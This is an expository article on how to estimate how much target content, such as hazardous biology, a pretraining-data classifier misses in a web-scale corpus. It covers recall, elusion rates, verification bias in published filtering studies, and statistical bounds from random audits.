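# Estimating how much target content a data classifier misses in a web-scale corpus

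## What is a missed document, and why is it harder to count than a false alarm?

A large language model learns from a training corpus, a collection of text that its developer gathers mostly from the public web. The corpus is made up of documents, each usually a single web page, article or file. Software splits each document into tokens, the words and word fragments that the model learns to predict. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes a web corpus of 24 trillion tokens. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues trained fairly small models on about 500 million documents. People can read only a tiny fraction of a collection that size, so developers rely on software or samples to learn what it contains.

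Developers sometimes want to keep certain text out of a model's training data. They define the target content, such as biology that could help someone build a weapon, and run every document through a classifier, a program that estimates whether a document fits the definition. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this kind with two stages. The first stage searches for terms from a blocklist and passes any document with fewer than two of them, which let 91.58% of the pretraining documents through with no further check. In the second stage, a small language model estimates the probability that each remaining document is target content. The filter removes documents that score above a fixed threshold. A dangerous document that uses none of the blocked terms never reaches the second stage, so we treat the two stages as one classifier when we count errors.

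The developer chooses the threshold. A lower threshold catches more targets but also more harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried thresholds that filtered from 3% to 50% of all tokens. The threshold divides the corpus into flagged documents, which the developer removes or tags, and kept documents, which the model trains on as ordinary text.

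### The two-by-two table

A miss, or false negative, is a target document that the classifier fails to flag. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless document that it flags. Identifying either mistake requires a reference label, which is the judgement (usually an expert's) treated as correct when scoring the classifier.

Take a corpus of 1 billion documents, 20,000 of them targets, and a classifier that flags 95% of the targets. Suppose also that one flagged document in ten is really a target. The four groups then look like this:

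| | Target | Not target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19,000 | 171,000 (false alarms) | 190,000 |
| Kept | 1,000 (misses) | 999,809,000 | 999,810,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 999,980,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios or counts from this table.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | targets ÷ all documents, before filtering | 1 in 50,000 |
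| Recall | flagged targets ÷ all targets | 95% |
| False-negative rate | misses ÷ all targets (one minus recall) | 5% |
| Precision | flagged targets ÷ all flagged documents | 10% |
| Elusion rate | misses ÷ all kept documents | about 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Leakage | number of targets among the kept documents | 1,000 |

When a developer filters by removal, a false alarm takes a harmless document out of training, while a miss leaves target content in, and the model learns from it as it does from any other document. Some developers tag target content instead of removing it. The method in *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a special warning token at random points in text that a safety score marks as unsafe, and never in text that scores as safe, so that the token becomes a dependable sign of unsafe material. A missed document enters training without the token, which makes the sign less dependable.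 Minder and colleagues add short written reflections on a document's ethics instead of a tag, and a missed document gets no reflection. How many misses it takes to change the trained model's behavior is a separate, experimental question.

Of the measures in the table, the elusion rate is the one an auditor can get at most directly, by drawing kept documents at random and reading them. It is also very easy to misread. Written out,

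elusion rate = prevalence × false-negative rate ÷ share of documents kept.

When targets are rare and the classifier flags only a small share of documents, it keeps almost all of them, so the elusion rate is close to the prevalence times the false-negative rate. The elusion rate therefore cannot be much higher than the prevalence, however poor the classifier is. If the classifier in the example found only half the targets, it would leave 10,000 misses, but the elusion rate would be only 1 in 100,000. A classifier that flagged nothing would miss every target, yet its elusion rate would be 1 in 50,000, or 0.002%, and 99.998% of the documents it kept would be free of target content. Overall accuracy, the share of all documents that a classifier sorts correctly, has the same defect, because the classifier that flags nothing is also 99.998% accurate.

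To get from the elusion rate to recall, one also needs the number of targets in the flagged pile:

recall = flagged targets ÷ (flagged targets + misses).

A difference of a few missed documents per million can separate an excellent filter from a mediocre one. Suppose the developer has established that the flagged pile holds 19,000 targets but doesn't yet know how many are in the kept pile. Recall would be 95% at an elusion rate of one per million, about 90% at two, about 66% at ten, and 50% at nineteen. (Ten per million meant 50% recall in the earlier example because that corpus held 20,000 targets in all; this one would hold about 29,000.)

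### Why the kept pile is so much harder to audit

Precision can be measured with a small sample. Someone who reads 400 randomly chosen flagged documents and finds about 40 targets knows the precision to within roughly three percentage points. In 400 kept documents, the same reader would expect to find 0.0004 misses, because on average only one kept document in a million is a miss.

Finding no misses in a sample of kept documents is therefore the normal outcome, and it is weak evidence that the filter works. In the worked example, a random sample of 10,000 kept documents would contain no misses 99% of the time. That figure would be about 90% at 50% recall, and about 82% with no filter at all. Statistical bounds determine what larger samples can establish, but 10,000 documents is already a lot for experts to read, and a sample of that size barely distinguishes a good filter from no filter.

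The problem is older than language models. In legal discovery, lawyers search a company's files for documents relevant to a lawsuit and must show that they haven't missed too many. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warned that relevant documents are sparse among the many that a search doesn't retrieve, so a small sample of those may contain none and suggest perfect recall. In one of his examples, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, of which half are relevant, and leaves 100,000, of which 3,000 are relevant, so true recall is 25%. An auditor who reads 100 documents from each group will estimate 31% on average, and roughly one such audit in twenty will find no relevant documents in the unretrieved group and estimate 100%. This happens even though 3% of the unretrieved documents are relevant, a density 30,000 times that of the misses in the worked example. Webber also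 noted that people who evaluate their own search and report only the estimate have an incentive to read fewer documents, because smaller samples tend to give higher recall estimates.

Audits therefore tend to check flagged documents, where targets are easier to find. Minder and colleagues used a classifier that grades documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe), and treated grades 3 and above as harmful. They had Claude Opus 4.6, a language model, re-grade nearly 2,000 of these flagged documents. Of 975 that the classifier had put at grade 5, the model confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign. Typical false alarms were domain-registration records, spam and safety data sheets. These results are useful for assessing precision, but they don't cover the roughly 95% of distinct documents below grade 3. The researchers note that their audit "does not measure false negatives below the annotation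 threshold."

Recall can be measured on documents whose labels are already known, but the result may not hold for the rest of the corpus. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports that its subject label for mathematics selects 98.0% of a set of vetted maths pages and only 0.5% of the corpus. The 98.0% figure is sound for the vetted pages, but whether it holds for other maths pages on the web depends on how closely they resemble the vetted ones. There is reason to doubt that they do, because a page enters such a set only if a person or program has found it, so the pages that are hard to find are the most likely to be absent.

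In *Detecting Sensitive Personal Information in Japanese Pre-Training Corpora for Large Language Models*, Minamoto, Oda and Kawahara (2026) trained a classifier to find texts that disclose an identifiable person's medical history, criminal record and similar matters that Japanese law protects. Language models supplied the labels, and they acknowledge that the classifier cannot learn to recognise texts those models cannot detect. Such texts do not appear as targets in the test set either, so the measured recall leaves them out.

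Precision also fell, but the team could see the drop by checking what the classifier detected. Their best classifier scored above 0.95 on every measure in tests on labelled data, in which they had set the share of target documents at one in ten. They then ran it on about a million web texts and had two people read samples of what it detected. One reader found protected information in 47% of the samples, and the other in 45%. The team attributed the drop mainly to texts that discuss illness, crime or disability without disclosing anything protected about an identifiable person.

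The rarity of targets alone can lower precision far more. The classifier in the worked example raises a false alarm on only 0.017% of harmless documents. Its precision would be 99.98% on a test set of half targets and half randomly chosen harmless documents, but it is 10% in the corpus. Reviewing a few hundred flagged documents is enough to reveal that precision was overestimated, while detecting an inflated recall figure takes more work.

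A developer can do without sampling only when a program can recognise the target exactly, by some distinctive signature. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports a search for pages produced by Nepenthes, a tool that feeds web crawlers a maze of machine-generated text. The search covered more than 443 million documents in FineWeb, a public training corpus, and found one such page, so a target can be far rarer than 1 in 50,000. A target defined by its meaning, such as hazardous biology, has no such signature. If a program could reliably recognise every instance, the developer would use it as the filter, and there would be no misses to count.

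### What counts as one miss

The 1,000 misses in the example are documents, but misses can also be counted in other units. A long toxicology thesis, for instance, might contain one dangerous page. A classifier that keeps the thesis has missed a document if the definition covers any document that contains a target passage. If the definition covers only documents mainly about the target, keeping the thesis is correct, and the dangerous page goes into training without being counted as an error.

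Rathi and Radford recall a case of this from GPT-2, an early language model. Its developers trained it on English documents, some of which quoted a little French, and the model learned basic French. An audit of that corpus could have reported zero leakage if it counted French documents rather than French tokens. This is part of the argument for filtering tokens, because a document filter can catch every stray passage only by removing a lot of the harmless text around it.

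Counting tokens instead of documents also gives longer missed documents more weight. A thousand missed documents of 1,000 tokens each let through a million tokens, while a thousand missed book chapters could let through ten or twenty times as many. In Minder and colleagues' corpus, documents the classifier graded as harmful made up 4.7% of the distinct documents in the source pool and 5.5% of the tokens in the training set.

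Repeated documents also complicate the count. The corpus that Minder and colleagues drew on repeats some documents two to seven times, because its compilers wanted the model to see more of the text they rated as high quality. The classifier scores each document once and the software gives every copy the same score, so one error on a repeated document becomes as many as seven in training. Suppose that in the worked example the 1,000 missed documents each appear seven times and the 19,000 flagged ones once. Recall is 95% if we count distinct documents, but 73% (19,000 out of 26,000) if we count every copy. That example is extreme, but it is a concern that copies could lower recall, because well-written technical text may be the kind that a quality filter marks for repetition.

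Some targets are common, although the examples so far have assumed they are rare. Minamoto and colleagues detected people's names in 1.06 million of 2.61 million Japanese web texts, about 41%. From the same texts they extracted 1,216 with legally sensitive information, about 1 in 2,100, which is probably an undercount because their procedure favoured precision. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used a keyword filter to find writing about AI systems, and it flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. Some of the flagged documents were false alarms, since the filter's designers favoured recall, but writing about AI is clearly a more common target than weapons biology.

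Misses are mostly easy to measure when the target is common. If 40% of a billion documents were targets and a classifier flagged 95% of them with no false alarms, 20 million misses would remain among 620 million kept documents, an elusion rate of 3.2%. A random sample of 1,000 kept documents would contain about 32 misses, enough to estimate recall quite well. At the same recall, leakage would be 20,000 times what it is in the rare case.

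## How have published filtering projects measured their misses?

Three projects published in 2025 and 2026 give figures that bear on how much their filters miss. Each team ran its filter on a set of labelled documents it had assembled, and none used a random sample of the documents its filter had kept. Each figure therefore depends on how the labelled documents were chosen.

### A test set the filter had already screened

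O'Brien and colleagues give the most detail. They filtered a pretraining corpus of 409,935,485 web documents for what they call proxy knowledge, which is biology that resembles what a bioweapons maker would need but is harmless enough to study openly. Their examples came from WMDP, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions on such knowledge. WMDP's makers also released thousands of labelled scientific papers.

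To build the blocklist, the team had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, extract technical keywords from 15,231 target papers and then confirm that each keyword was relevant to biological risk. They dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. The blocklist passed 91.58% of the corpus, about 375 million documents. In the pretraining data for their two main filtered models, the team removed the other 8.42% without running the second-stage classifier on it. They used that classifier for only one of the two models, on the annealing data, a smaller set of higher-quality text used at the end of training. For most of the training text, a miss was therefore a target document that the blocklist passed.

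The test set had three sources:

| Source of the test documents | Targets | Non-targets |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled collections released with WMDP | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Rewrites of those documents by a language model | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 1,027 | 6,637 |
| Total | 10,809 | 19,521 |

Almost all the labelled documents were scientific papers, and the team worried that a classifier trained on papers would struggle with other kinds of writing. They therefore used a smaller Llama model to rewrite each target paper as a lecture transcript, an exam and an article.

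Of the 9,782 targets that were papers or rewrites, the blocklist caught 98.02% and missed about 194. The team took the keywords from one set of papers, tuned the list on a second and measured recall on a third, so the figure is sound for documents of this kind. But these documents are easy for the filter to catch, because the keywords came from the same collection as the test papers and a full scientific paper has thousands of words in which two of the 6,178 terms can appear. The rewrites probably keep much of the technical vocabulary. The blocklist is much more likely to miss a forum post that explains one laboratory technique in plain words, and the test set included such posts only if the blocklist had already caught them.

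That exception comes from the third row of the table. To bring in ordinary web text, the team had Llama label about 75,000 web documents, and about a tenth of these went into the test set. Recall then rose slightly, to 98.21%. However, the team had taken all 75,000 from documents that the blocklist had already escalated for review. Every target among them was a document the blocklist had caught, so none of them could reveal a miss. The published figure follows from simple arithmetic:

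- flagged papers and rewrites: 98.02% of 9,782 ≈ 9,588
- flagged web documents: 1,027 of 1,027
- recall: (9,588 + 1,027) ÷ 10,809 = 98.21%

The precision figures fit the same explanation. Precision fell from 58.28% to 44.02% when the web documents were added, which implies about 6,635 more false alarms. The web documents included 6,637 non-targets. The blocklist therefore flagged practically every web document in the test set, target or not, because those documents had been chosen for the test set by being flagged.

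Epidemiologists call this problem verification bias, which arises when the result of a test decides who gets the reference check. If a hospital takes biopsies only from patients whose scans look suspicious, the scan will seem to miss nothing, because nobody looks for cancer in the patients with clear scans. Collecting more data in the same way makes the estimate worse. If O'Brien and colleagues had put ten times as many of these web targets into the test set, measured recall would have risen to about 99.0% with no change to the filter.

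They write that the results "suggest that the vast majority of proxy documents are likely being filtered." That may well be true, but the evidence comes from papers and rewrites of papers, so recall on the rest of the web is unknown.

The team could have learned a good deal about its misses by putting the same labelling effort into the kept documents. Llama judged about 11% of the 75,000 escalated documents to be targets. If those documents were typical of the 34.5 million that the blocklist flagged, the flagged pile held about 3.9 million targets, so this target is far more common than the 1 in 50,000 of the worked example. Recall of 98.21% would then mean about 72,000 misses among the kept documents, or one in 5,200. Recall of 50% would mean one in 95. A random sample of 75,000 kept documents would contain about 14 misses in the first case and nearly 800 in the second. Someone would have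 to check the documents that Llama picked out, because its false alarms could easily outnumber 14 real misses. The labelling itself would have taken little computation. The team's compute budget lists a step called "Llama 3.3 70B Distillation", apparently this labelling, at about 0.14% of the computation needed to train one model.

The second-stage classifier has the opposite problem, because O'Brien and colleagues describe its training settings and threshold but give no recall for it. They acknowledge that it reduces false alarms but increases misses. The Llama-labelled web documents would have made a fair test for this stage, since the classifier only receives documents that the blocklist has escalated. Its recall matters because the recall of a two-stage filter is the product of the two stages' recalls. If the blocklist caught 98% of targets and the classifier caught 95% of those, the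 filter would catch about 93%.

Published recall figures tend to be repeated without the conditions under which they were measured. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Data Filtering*, a study of a different way to remove knowledge from models, that this filter "achieves only 44% precision at 98% recall", without mentioning the test set. The recall has the limits just described, and the precision doesn't carry over to the web either, though a reader would naturally assume that both do. More than a third of the test documents were targets, and precision was only about 11% in the flagged web documents that Llama labelled.

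### Synthetic test documents and the F1 score

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2025), compares several classifiers for removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team began with no labelled documents. The two best classifiers were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the team prompted with a written definition of harmful content, and a much smaller language model, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled examples.

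They generated their own test documents. For the harmful ones, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals answered weapons-related questions from WMDP. For the harmless ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark. On this set, the prompted classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 and the fine-tuned classifier had 0.94.

F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

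F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, so it is useful for ranking classifiers, but the miss rate can't be calculated from it without knowing the precision. An F1 of 0.94 fits any recall from about 89% (with perfect precision) to 100% (with precision of about 89%). For 0.96, the range is about 92% to 100%. The classifier with the lower F1 may therefore have missed fewer harmful documents.

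F1 also weights misses and false positives equally. A developer worried about weapons knowledge may not want that, and can set a more cautious threshold. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) ranked web documents by medical content and removed the highest-scoring ones until 20% of the corpus's tokens were gone. In their tests, they counted a document as medical only if it scored high enough for the top 5%. Removing 20% discards more harmless text than a narrower cut would, but it leaves less medical text in the training data.

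Answers written by a chatbot may not resemble harmful documents on the web. An answer to a benchmark question is presumably on topic throughout, while a web page may include the same information within a long discussion of something else or spread it over a badly formatted table. The test may also have favoured the prompted classifier, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the documents and judged them.

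Chen and colleagues have some evidence that the synthetic test was misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over the whole corpus, so they scanned it with the fine-tuned classifier, and in one variant they added the prompted classifier as a second step. The combination filtered worse than the fine-tuned classifier alone, although the F1 scores had suggested that the second step would help. Models trained on the data it filtered did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The team suggests that real pretraining documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that a prompt may be a poor way to convey a subtle definition of harm.

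The second step may also have added misses. If it reviewed only what the first step had flagged, as the name "2-step" suggests, it could put documents back but never remove more, so any target it wrongly cleared became an additional miss. That would explain a weaker filter, though probably not a score above the unfiltered model's, which may be noise. Either way, the ranking from the synthetic test didn't hold up on real text, so there is little reason to trust the test's absolute scores. The F1 of 0.94 supports the claim that the fine-tuned classifier can tell clear-cut weapons answers from clear-cut science answers, but it is not an estimate of the share of harmful web documents that the filter missed.

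The team also read samples of the real documents that the filter had flagged and found that they matched the information it was meant to remove. This suggests that the filter's precision is good, but like the audits of flagged text described earlier, it can't reveal misses.

### Tuning on the test set

The filter in *Alignment Pretraining* targeted writing about AI, especially writing that shows AI systems behaving badly. It used a manually written blocklist. Some terms were enough to flag a document on their own, including "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" and "RLHF" (a method for training chatbots). Otherwise, the filter flagged a document only if it contained both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a second word such as "kills" or "dangerous".

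To check recall, the designers labelled 529 documents. Of these, 230 were targets, which they defined as writing about misaligned AI or about other intelligent non-human beings in conflict with people. The rest included neutral writing about AI and documents on unrelated subjects. The designers required the blocklist to catch all 230 targets and flag less than 10% of the training data. The final version flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the data for a later training stage.

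The 100% recall was a design goal for a known set of 230 documents, so it doesn't measure how much the filter misses elsewhere. Anyone can reach 100% on a known set by reading each document the list misses, finding a distinctive word in it and adding that word to the list. The limit on flagged data keeps the list from growing too broad, but it doesn't make the 230 documents an independent test. If they had been a fresh random sample of target documents, catching all of them would have been good evidence that the false-negative rate was below about 1.3%. Because they were used to tune the list, catching them all shows only that the list covers the examples its designers had in mind.

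An easy improvement would have been to set aside half of the labelled documents until the list was final, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their papers. That would have dealt with the tuning but not with the way the documents were found. Most came from three places: web pages containing science-fiction terms, the discussion forum LessWrong, and a collection of AI safety literature called StampyAI. A list of terms is good at catching pages that were found by searching for terms, which is a milder version of the verification bias in the biology filter. Forum posts and papers about AI safety are also full of the field's own vocabulary. A short story in which a machine with an invented name turns on its makers could get past the blocklist if the author never calls the machine a robot or an AI, and it would also have been unlikely to be among the 529.

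The 230 targets also cover less than the filter was meant to catch. Its designers hoped to catch "most references to AI systems and nearly all negative portrayals of AI", but the recall criterion covers only the negative portrayals. A neutral news story about a chatbot could get through the filter without counting as a miss.

### Replacement text can add misses

Leakage depends on what a developer does after filtering as well as on the filter's recall. All three teams wanted the filtered and unfiltered models to train on equal amounts of data, so they had to make up for the text they had removed.

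*Alignment Pretraining* replaced the removed documents with random draws from the kept ones. This repetition brought 453.5 billion tokens of distinct text up to 500 billion, so the model trained on each missed document about 1.1 times on average instead of once. Chen and colleagues filtered a larger pool, so their replacements were new documents, which presumably included misses at about the same rate as the rest.

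In the annealing stage of their weaker filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the removed documents with others that contained blocked terms but that the second-stage classifier had approved. This was sensible, because without such replacements the model would have seen less science than the unfiltered one, making any comparison between them less fair. But it was also riskier, because the classifier's own misses are in the pool the replacements came from. If the classifier wrongly approved, say, one document in 200, extra draws from the pool would add misses at that rate, which is probably much higher than the rate among documents with no blocked terms.

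### Why the teams settled for these figures

The most basic reason was a lack of labelled data. Chen and colleagues say that none was available, so they generated their own. O'Brien and colleagues had expert-selected papers only because WMDP's creators had released them, and they describe the near-absence of other kinds of documents as a limitation. The rewrites and the Llama labels were attempts to address that limitation. This was reasonable for training a second-stage classifier, which needs training examples like the documents it will classify, but using the same documents to score the first stage caused problems.

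Two of the teams also tried to reduce misses rather than count them. O'Brien and colleagues "erred on the side of over-filtering to minimize false negatives", and the designers of the AI blocklist prioritized recall over precision for the same reason. In a summary of the biology project, O'Brien and colleagues write that removing around a tenth of the training data did little harm on most benchmarks, which led them to see under-filtering as a more common concern than over-filtering.

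Over-filtering reduces misses, and it may be the best policy when losing harmless text matters little. But it works only on documents that the filter comes close to catching. The strong version of the biology filter removed 9.36% of the annealing documents and the weak version 4.96%, yet both passed every document with fewer than two blocked terms. Those documents never reach the second stage, so making it stricter can't catch the targets among them. Over-filtering also doesn't measure misses, so a team that has done it still can't tell whether it has removed 90% of the targets or 99.9%.

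The projects had other aims as well. The AI blocklist was made for an experiment on whether writing about AI affects a model's behaviour, which only required removing most of the relevant text. Its designers say that their rule-based method is probably unsuitable for production training runs. The two weapons-related projects judged their filters mainly by testing the trained models on WMDP questions. This tests what a developer ultimately cares about, but it measures misses only indirectly, since a low score could mean that few targets got through or that the model was too small to learn from those that did.

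### What developers disclose about their own filters

These three teams published enough detail for an outsider to find the weak points. Commercial developers have generally published less. O'Brien and colleagues looked at documents from 2025 in which several developers mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but found no precise details of what the developers had filtered, how they had done it, how much they had removed or how they had evaluated the result.

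OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company filtered the training data for two open-weight models. OpenAI removed harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the weapons-related filters from GPT-4o. That description doesn't include how much text the filters removed or what share of the targets they caught. Even with a good recall figure from GPT-4o, OpenAI would need to measure recall again, because a filter's recall depends on the documents it runs over, and the newer models trained on a text-only dataset with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge.

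A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), reports that OpenAI also downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two. Downsampling can remove target content that a classifier misses, because it doesn't depend on recognising that content. If the sampling was random, it removed about half of whatever the filter missed in those datasets, along with about half of the harmless biology.

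Sparse reporting makes it hard to learn from filtering failures. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that some studies found filtering very effective against biological-risk knowledge, while another found it ineffective in gpt-oss. They say that precise comparison is difficult because model cards often omit details such as how much data was filtered. A miss rate would be at least as useful, because without one nobody outside the company can tell whether the gpt-oss filter let too many targets through, or whether it caught nearly all of them and the model pieced the knowledge together from harmless text. A better filter could address the first problem, but filtering may be unable to prevent the second. Casper and colleagues also note that it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example,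 need more extensive filtering. If they do, a miss rate that was acceptable for one model may be too high for a larger successor.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is far more detailed on most subjects, but it gives no miss rate for the company's data filters. Reflection says that it filtered sexual and other "not safe for work" content from the pretraining corpus of Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, and scrubbed sensitive personal information. The report leaves detection "for individual harms" to future training runs, so Reflection apparently had no dedicated weapons filter to measure.

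The same report shows that a developer can test a classifier on ordinary web text when it has reason to. Reflection needed a classifier to pick out high-quality pages, and it compared its own with two public ones, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. One test used a sample of documents from the natural web distribution that were not in the classifier's training data, with reference labels from a language model. Another used a small set of difficult pages that the researchers hand-picked. The scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

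| Classifier | Natural web sample | Hand-picked pages |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 0.595 | 0.648 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 0.664 | 0.517 |
| Reflection's own | 0.949 | 0.913 |

Of the two public classifiers, FineWeb-Edu does better on the natural sample, but DCLM does better on the hand-picked pages, where FineWeb-Edu barely beats guessing. Some difference was to be expected because the hand-picked set was deliberately difficult, but a team with only that set would have ranked the two classifiers in the wrong order for ordinary web pages. Reflection treated both tests as checks that took few resources and relied mainly on a third, in which it trained models on the data each classifier selected.

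Quality is easier to test for than weapons content because good and bad pages are both plentiful. Weapons content is rare, which helps explain why safety teams test on curated or synthetic documents, but recall measured on those documents doesn't necessarily hold for the web.

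## How much can a plain random sample of kept documents show?

The most direct way to learn what a filter missed is to have someone read a random sample of the documents it kept. Lawyers call this an elusion test. In a large lawsuit, software ranks a company's files by likely relevance, and reviewers read from the top until they decide to stop. They then read a random sample of the unread files and multiply the relevant share by the total number of unread files to estimate how many relevant files they missed. An auditor of a training-data filter would do the same with the kept documents. We call each target document found in the sample a hit.

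Lawyers have good reason to check, because their own impression of how much they have found can be badly wrong. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied two lawyers defending a large corporate lawsuit with a collection of just under 40,000 documents. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and paralegals turned these into keyword searches. Each search continued until the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents. For the 40 requests where Blair and Maron estimated recall, it averaged 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Precision averaged 79%, which helps explain the lawyers' confidence, since they saw only what the searches returned and most of that was relevant.

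The searches failed mainly because people write about the same thing in different words. In documents about an accident, people called it an "event", a "difficulty" or an "unfortunate situation". One request began with three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 others that brought up more relevant documents. A blocklist can fail in the same way, although one with thousands of terms covers many more wordings than a lawyer's query.

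Blair and Maron looked for misses by sampling the parts of the unretrieved collection that they expected to be rich in relevant documents. For most requests, under 2% of the collection was relevant, and they judged that a plain random sample small enough to read would give too imprecise an answer. The lawyers judged the sampled documents without knowing that they came from the test. Blair and Maron did not count relevant documents elsewhere, so true recall was probably even lower than 20%. A prevalence of 2% is a thousand times that of the worked example, which has 20,000 targets in a billion documents.

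### What a sample with no hits can rule out

Suppose that a share p of the kept documents are targets. A document drawn at random is harmless with probability 1 − p, so a sample of n documents contains no hits with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest elusion rate that is reasonably compatible with finding nothing, set this probability to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

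p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

If a random sample of n kept documents contains no target content, the rule of three gives 3/n as a 95% upper confidence bound on the elusion rate, which is the share of kept documents that are target content. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one sample in twenty would contain no hits. The 95% describes how the method performs over many repeated samples, not the probability that one particular filter meets the bound.

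The size of the corpus does not appear in the formula because each draw has the same chance p of producing a target whether the pile holds a million documents or a billion. An auditor who never draws the same document twice does learn slightly more from a small pile, because the sample uses up more of it, but the difference is tiny unless the sample is a sizeable fraction of the pile. With 10,000 labels and no hits, the bound on the elusion rate is 0.0298% for a pile of 1 million documents and 0.0300% for a pile of 375 million.

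The bound on leakage, however, grows with the size of the pile, because leakage is the elusion rate multiplied by that size. With the same clean sample, the bound is about 300 misses in the pile of 1 million and more than 100,000 in the larger pile.

That larger pile is a real one: it is what the biology blocklist of O'Brien and colleagues passed. The rule of three gives these bounds for it:

| Kept documents labelled, with no hits | Highest elusion rate | Highest leakage |
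|---|---|---|
| 2,399 | 1 in 800 | 469,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 113,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 11,300 |
| 1.13 million | 1 in 375,000 | 1,000 |

An average legal reviewer gets through about 300 documents a day, according to *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024). At that pace, one person would need 33 working days to label 10,000 documents and about 15 years to label 1.13 million.

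The 2,399 in the table is a customary sample size in legal review. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation" on the number, which comes from the arithmetic of opinion polls. A random sample of about 2,400 estimates any share to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) points out that this margin of error means only that someone drew a random sample of 2,400, though reviewers often quote it as a mark of quality. In a set of 375 million documents, two percentage points is 7.5 million documents. When there are no hits, the rule of three gives a much tighter bound, but it still allows for as many as 469,000 target documents.

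### When the sample contains hits

For one or more hits, the usual exact method is the Clopper-Pearson bound. With k hits, the upper bound is the value of p at which a sample of n documents would contain k hits or fewer exactly 5% of the time:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i documents out of n. When k is zero, only (1 − p)^n remains on the left, so the rule of three is a special case. For rare targets and large samples, the answer is close to a fixed number divided by n:

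| Hits | Upper bound on elusion rate | Leakage estimate from 10,000 labels | Upper bound on leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 0 | 113,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 38,000 | 178,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 75,000 | 236,000 |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n | 188,000 | 395,000 |
| 10 | 17.0 ÷ n | 375,000 | 637,000 |

The last two columns are for the pile of 375 million. The bound is far above the estimate when there are few hits, and gets closer in relative terms as the number of hits grows.

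A real audit of this filter would probably have found at least one missed target. If the filter's recall on the whole corpus matched its recall on the test set, it missed about 72,000 targets. A random sample of 10,000 kept documents would then contain about two of them on average, and would contain none about 15% of the time.

This also means that the sample sizes for clean results are minimums. Suppose an auditor labels 1.13 million documents to show that leakage is below 1,000, and the true number of misses is 500. The sample will still contain at least one hit 78% of the time, and the auditor will then be unable to show that the filter meets the limit. Proving that a filter meets a limit takes either a filter that is far better than the limit or a sample well above the minimum.

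The auditor also needs a fresh sample after any change to the filter. If a developer finds two hits, adds their vocabulary to the blocklist and reports that the same sample is now clean, the result is worthless as a bound because the developer has tuned the filter on its test set. All the guarantees in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) require that the developer fix the filter and the audit rules before anyone looks at the labels.

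### Could a cleverer audit avoid the cost?

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that labels on flagged documents, however many, cannot establish any useful bound on misses, because two corpora can have identical flagged piles and completely different kept piles. They also prove that ruling out m misses requires labeling on the order of N ÷ m kept documents, where N is the size of the kept pile. This holds even if the auditor uses earlier labels to choose each document and has read every flagged document.

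If m misses could be anywhere among N kept documents, an auditor who reads n of them at random will find none of the misses with probability of about (1 − n/N)^m. A plain random sample therefore needs about 3N/m labels to bring that probability down to 5%. The reasoning is close to that behind the rule of three.

The proof therefore shows that plain random sampling is about as good as any method if the auditor assumes nothing about where the misses are. Assuming, for example, that misses are concentrated among documents with high classifier scores may reduce the number of labels needed, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption.

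### From leakage to recall

A bound on leakage becomes a bound on recall once the auditor knows how many targets the filter caught:

lowest recall = targets caught ÷ (targets caught + highest leakage)

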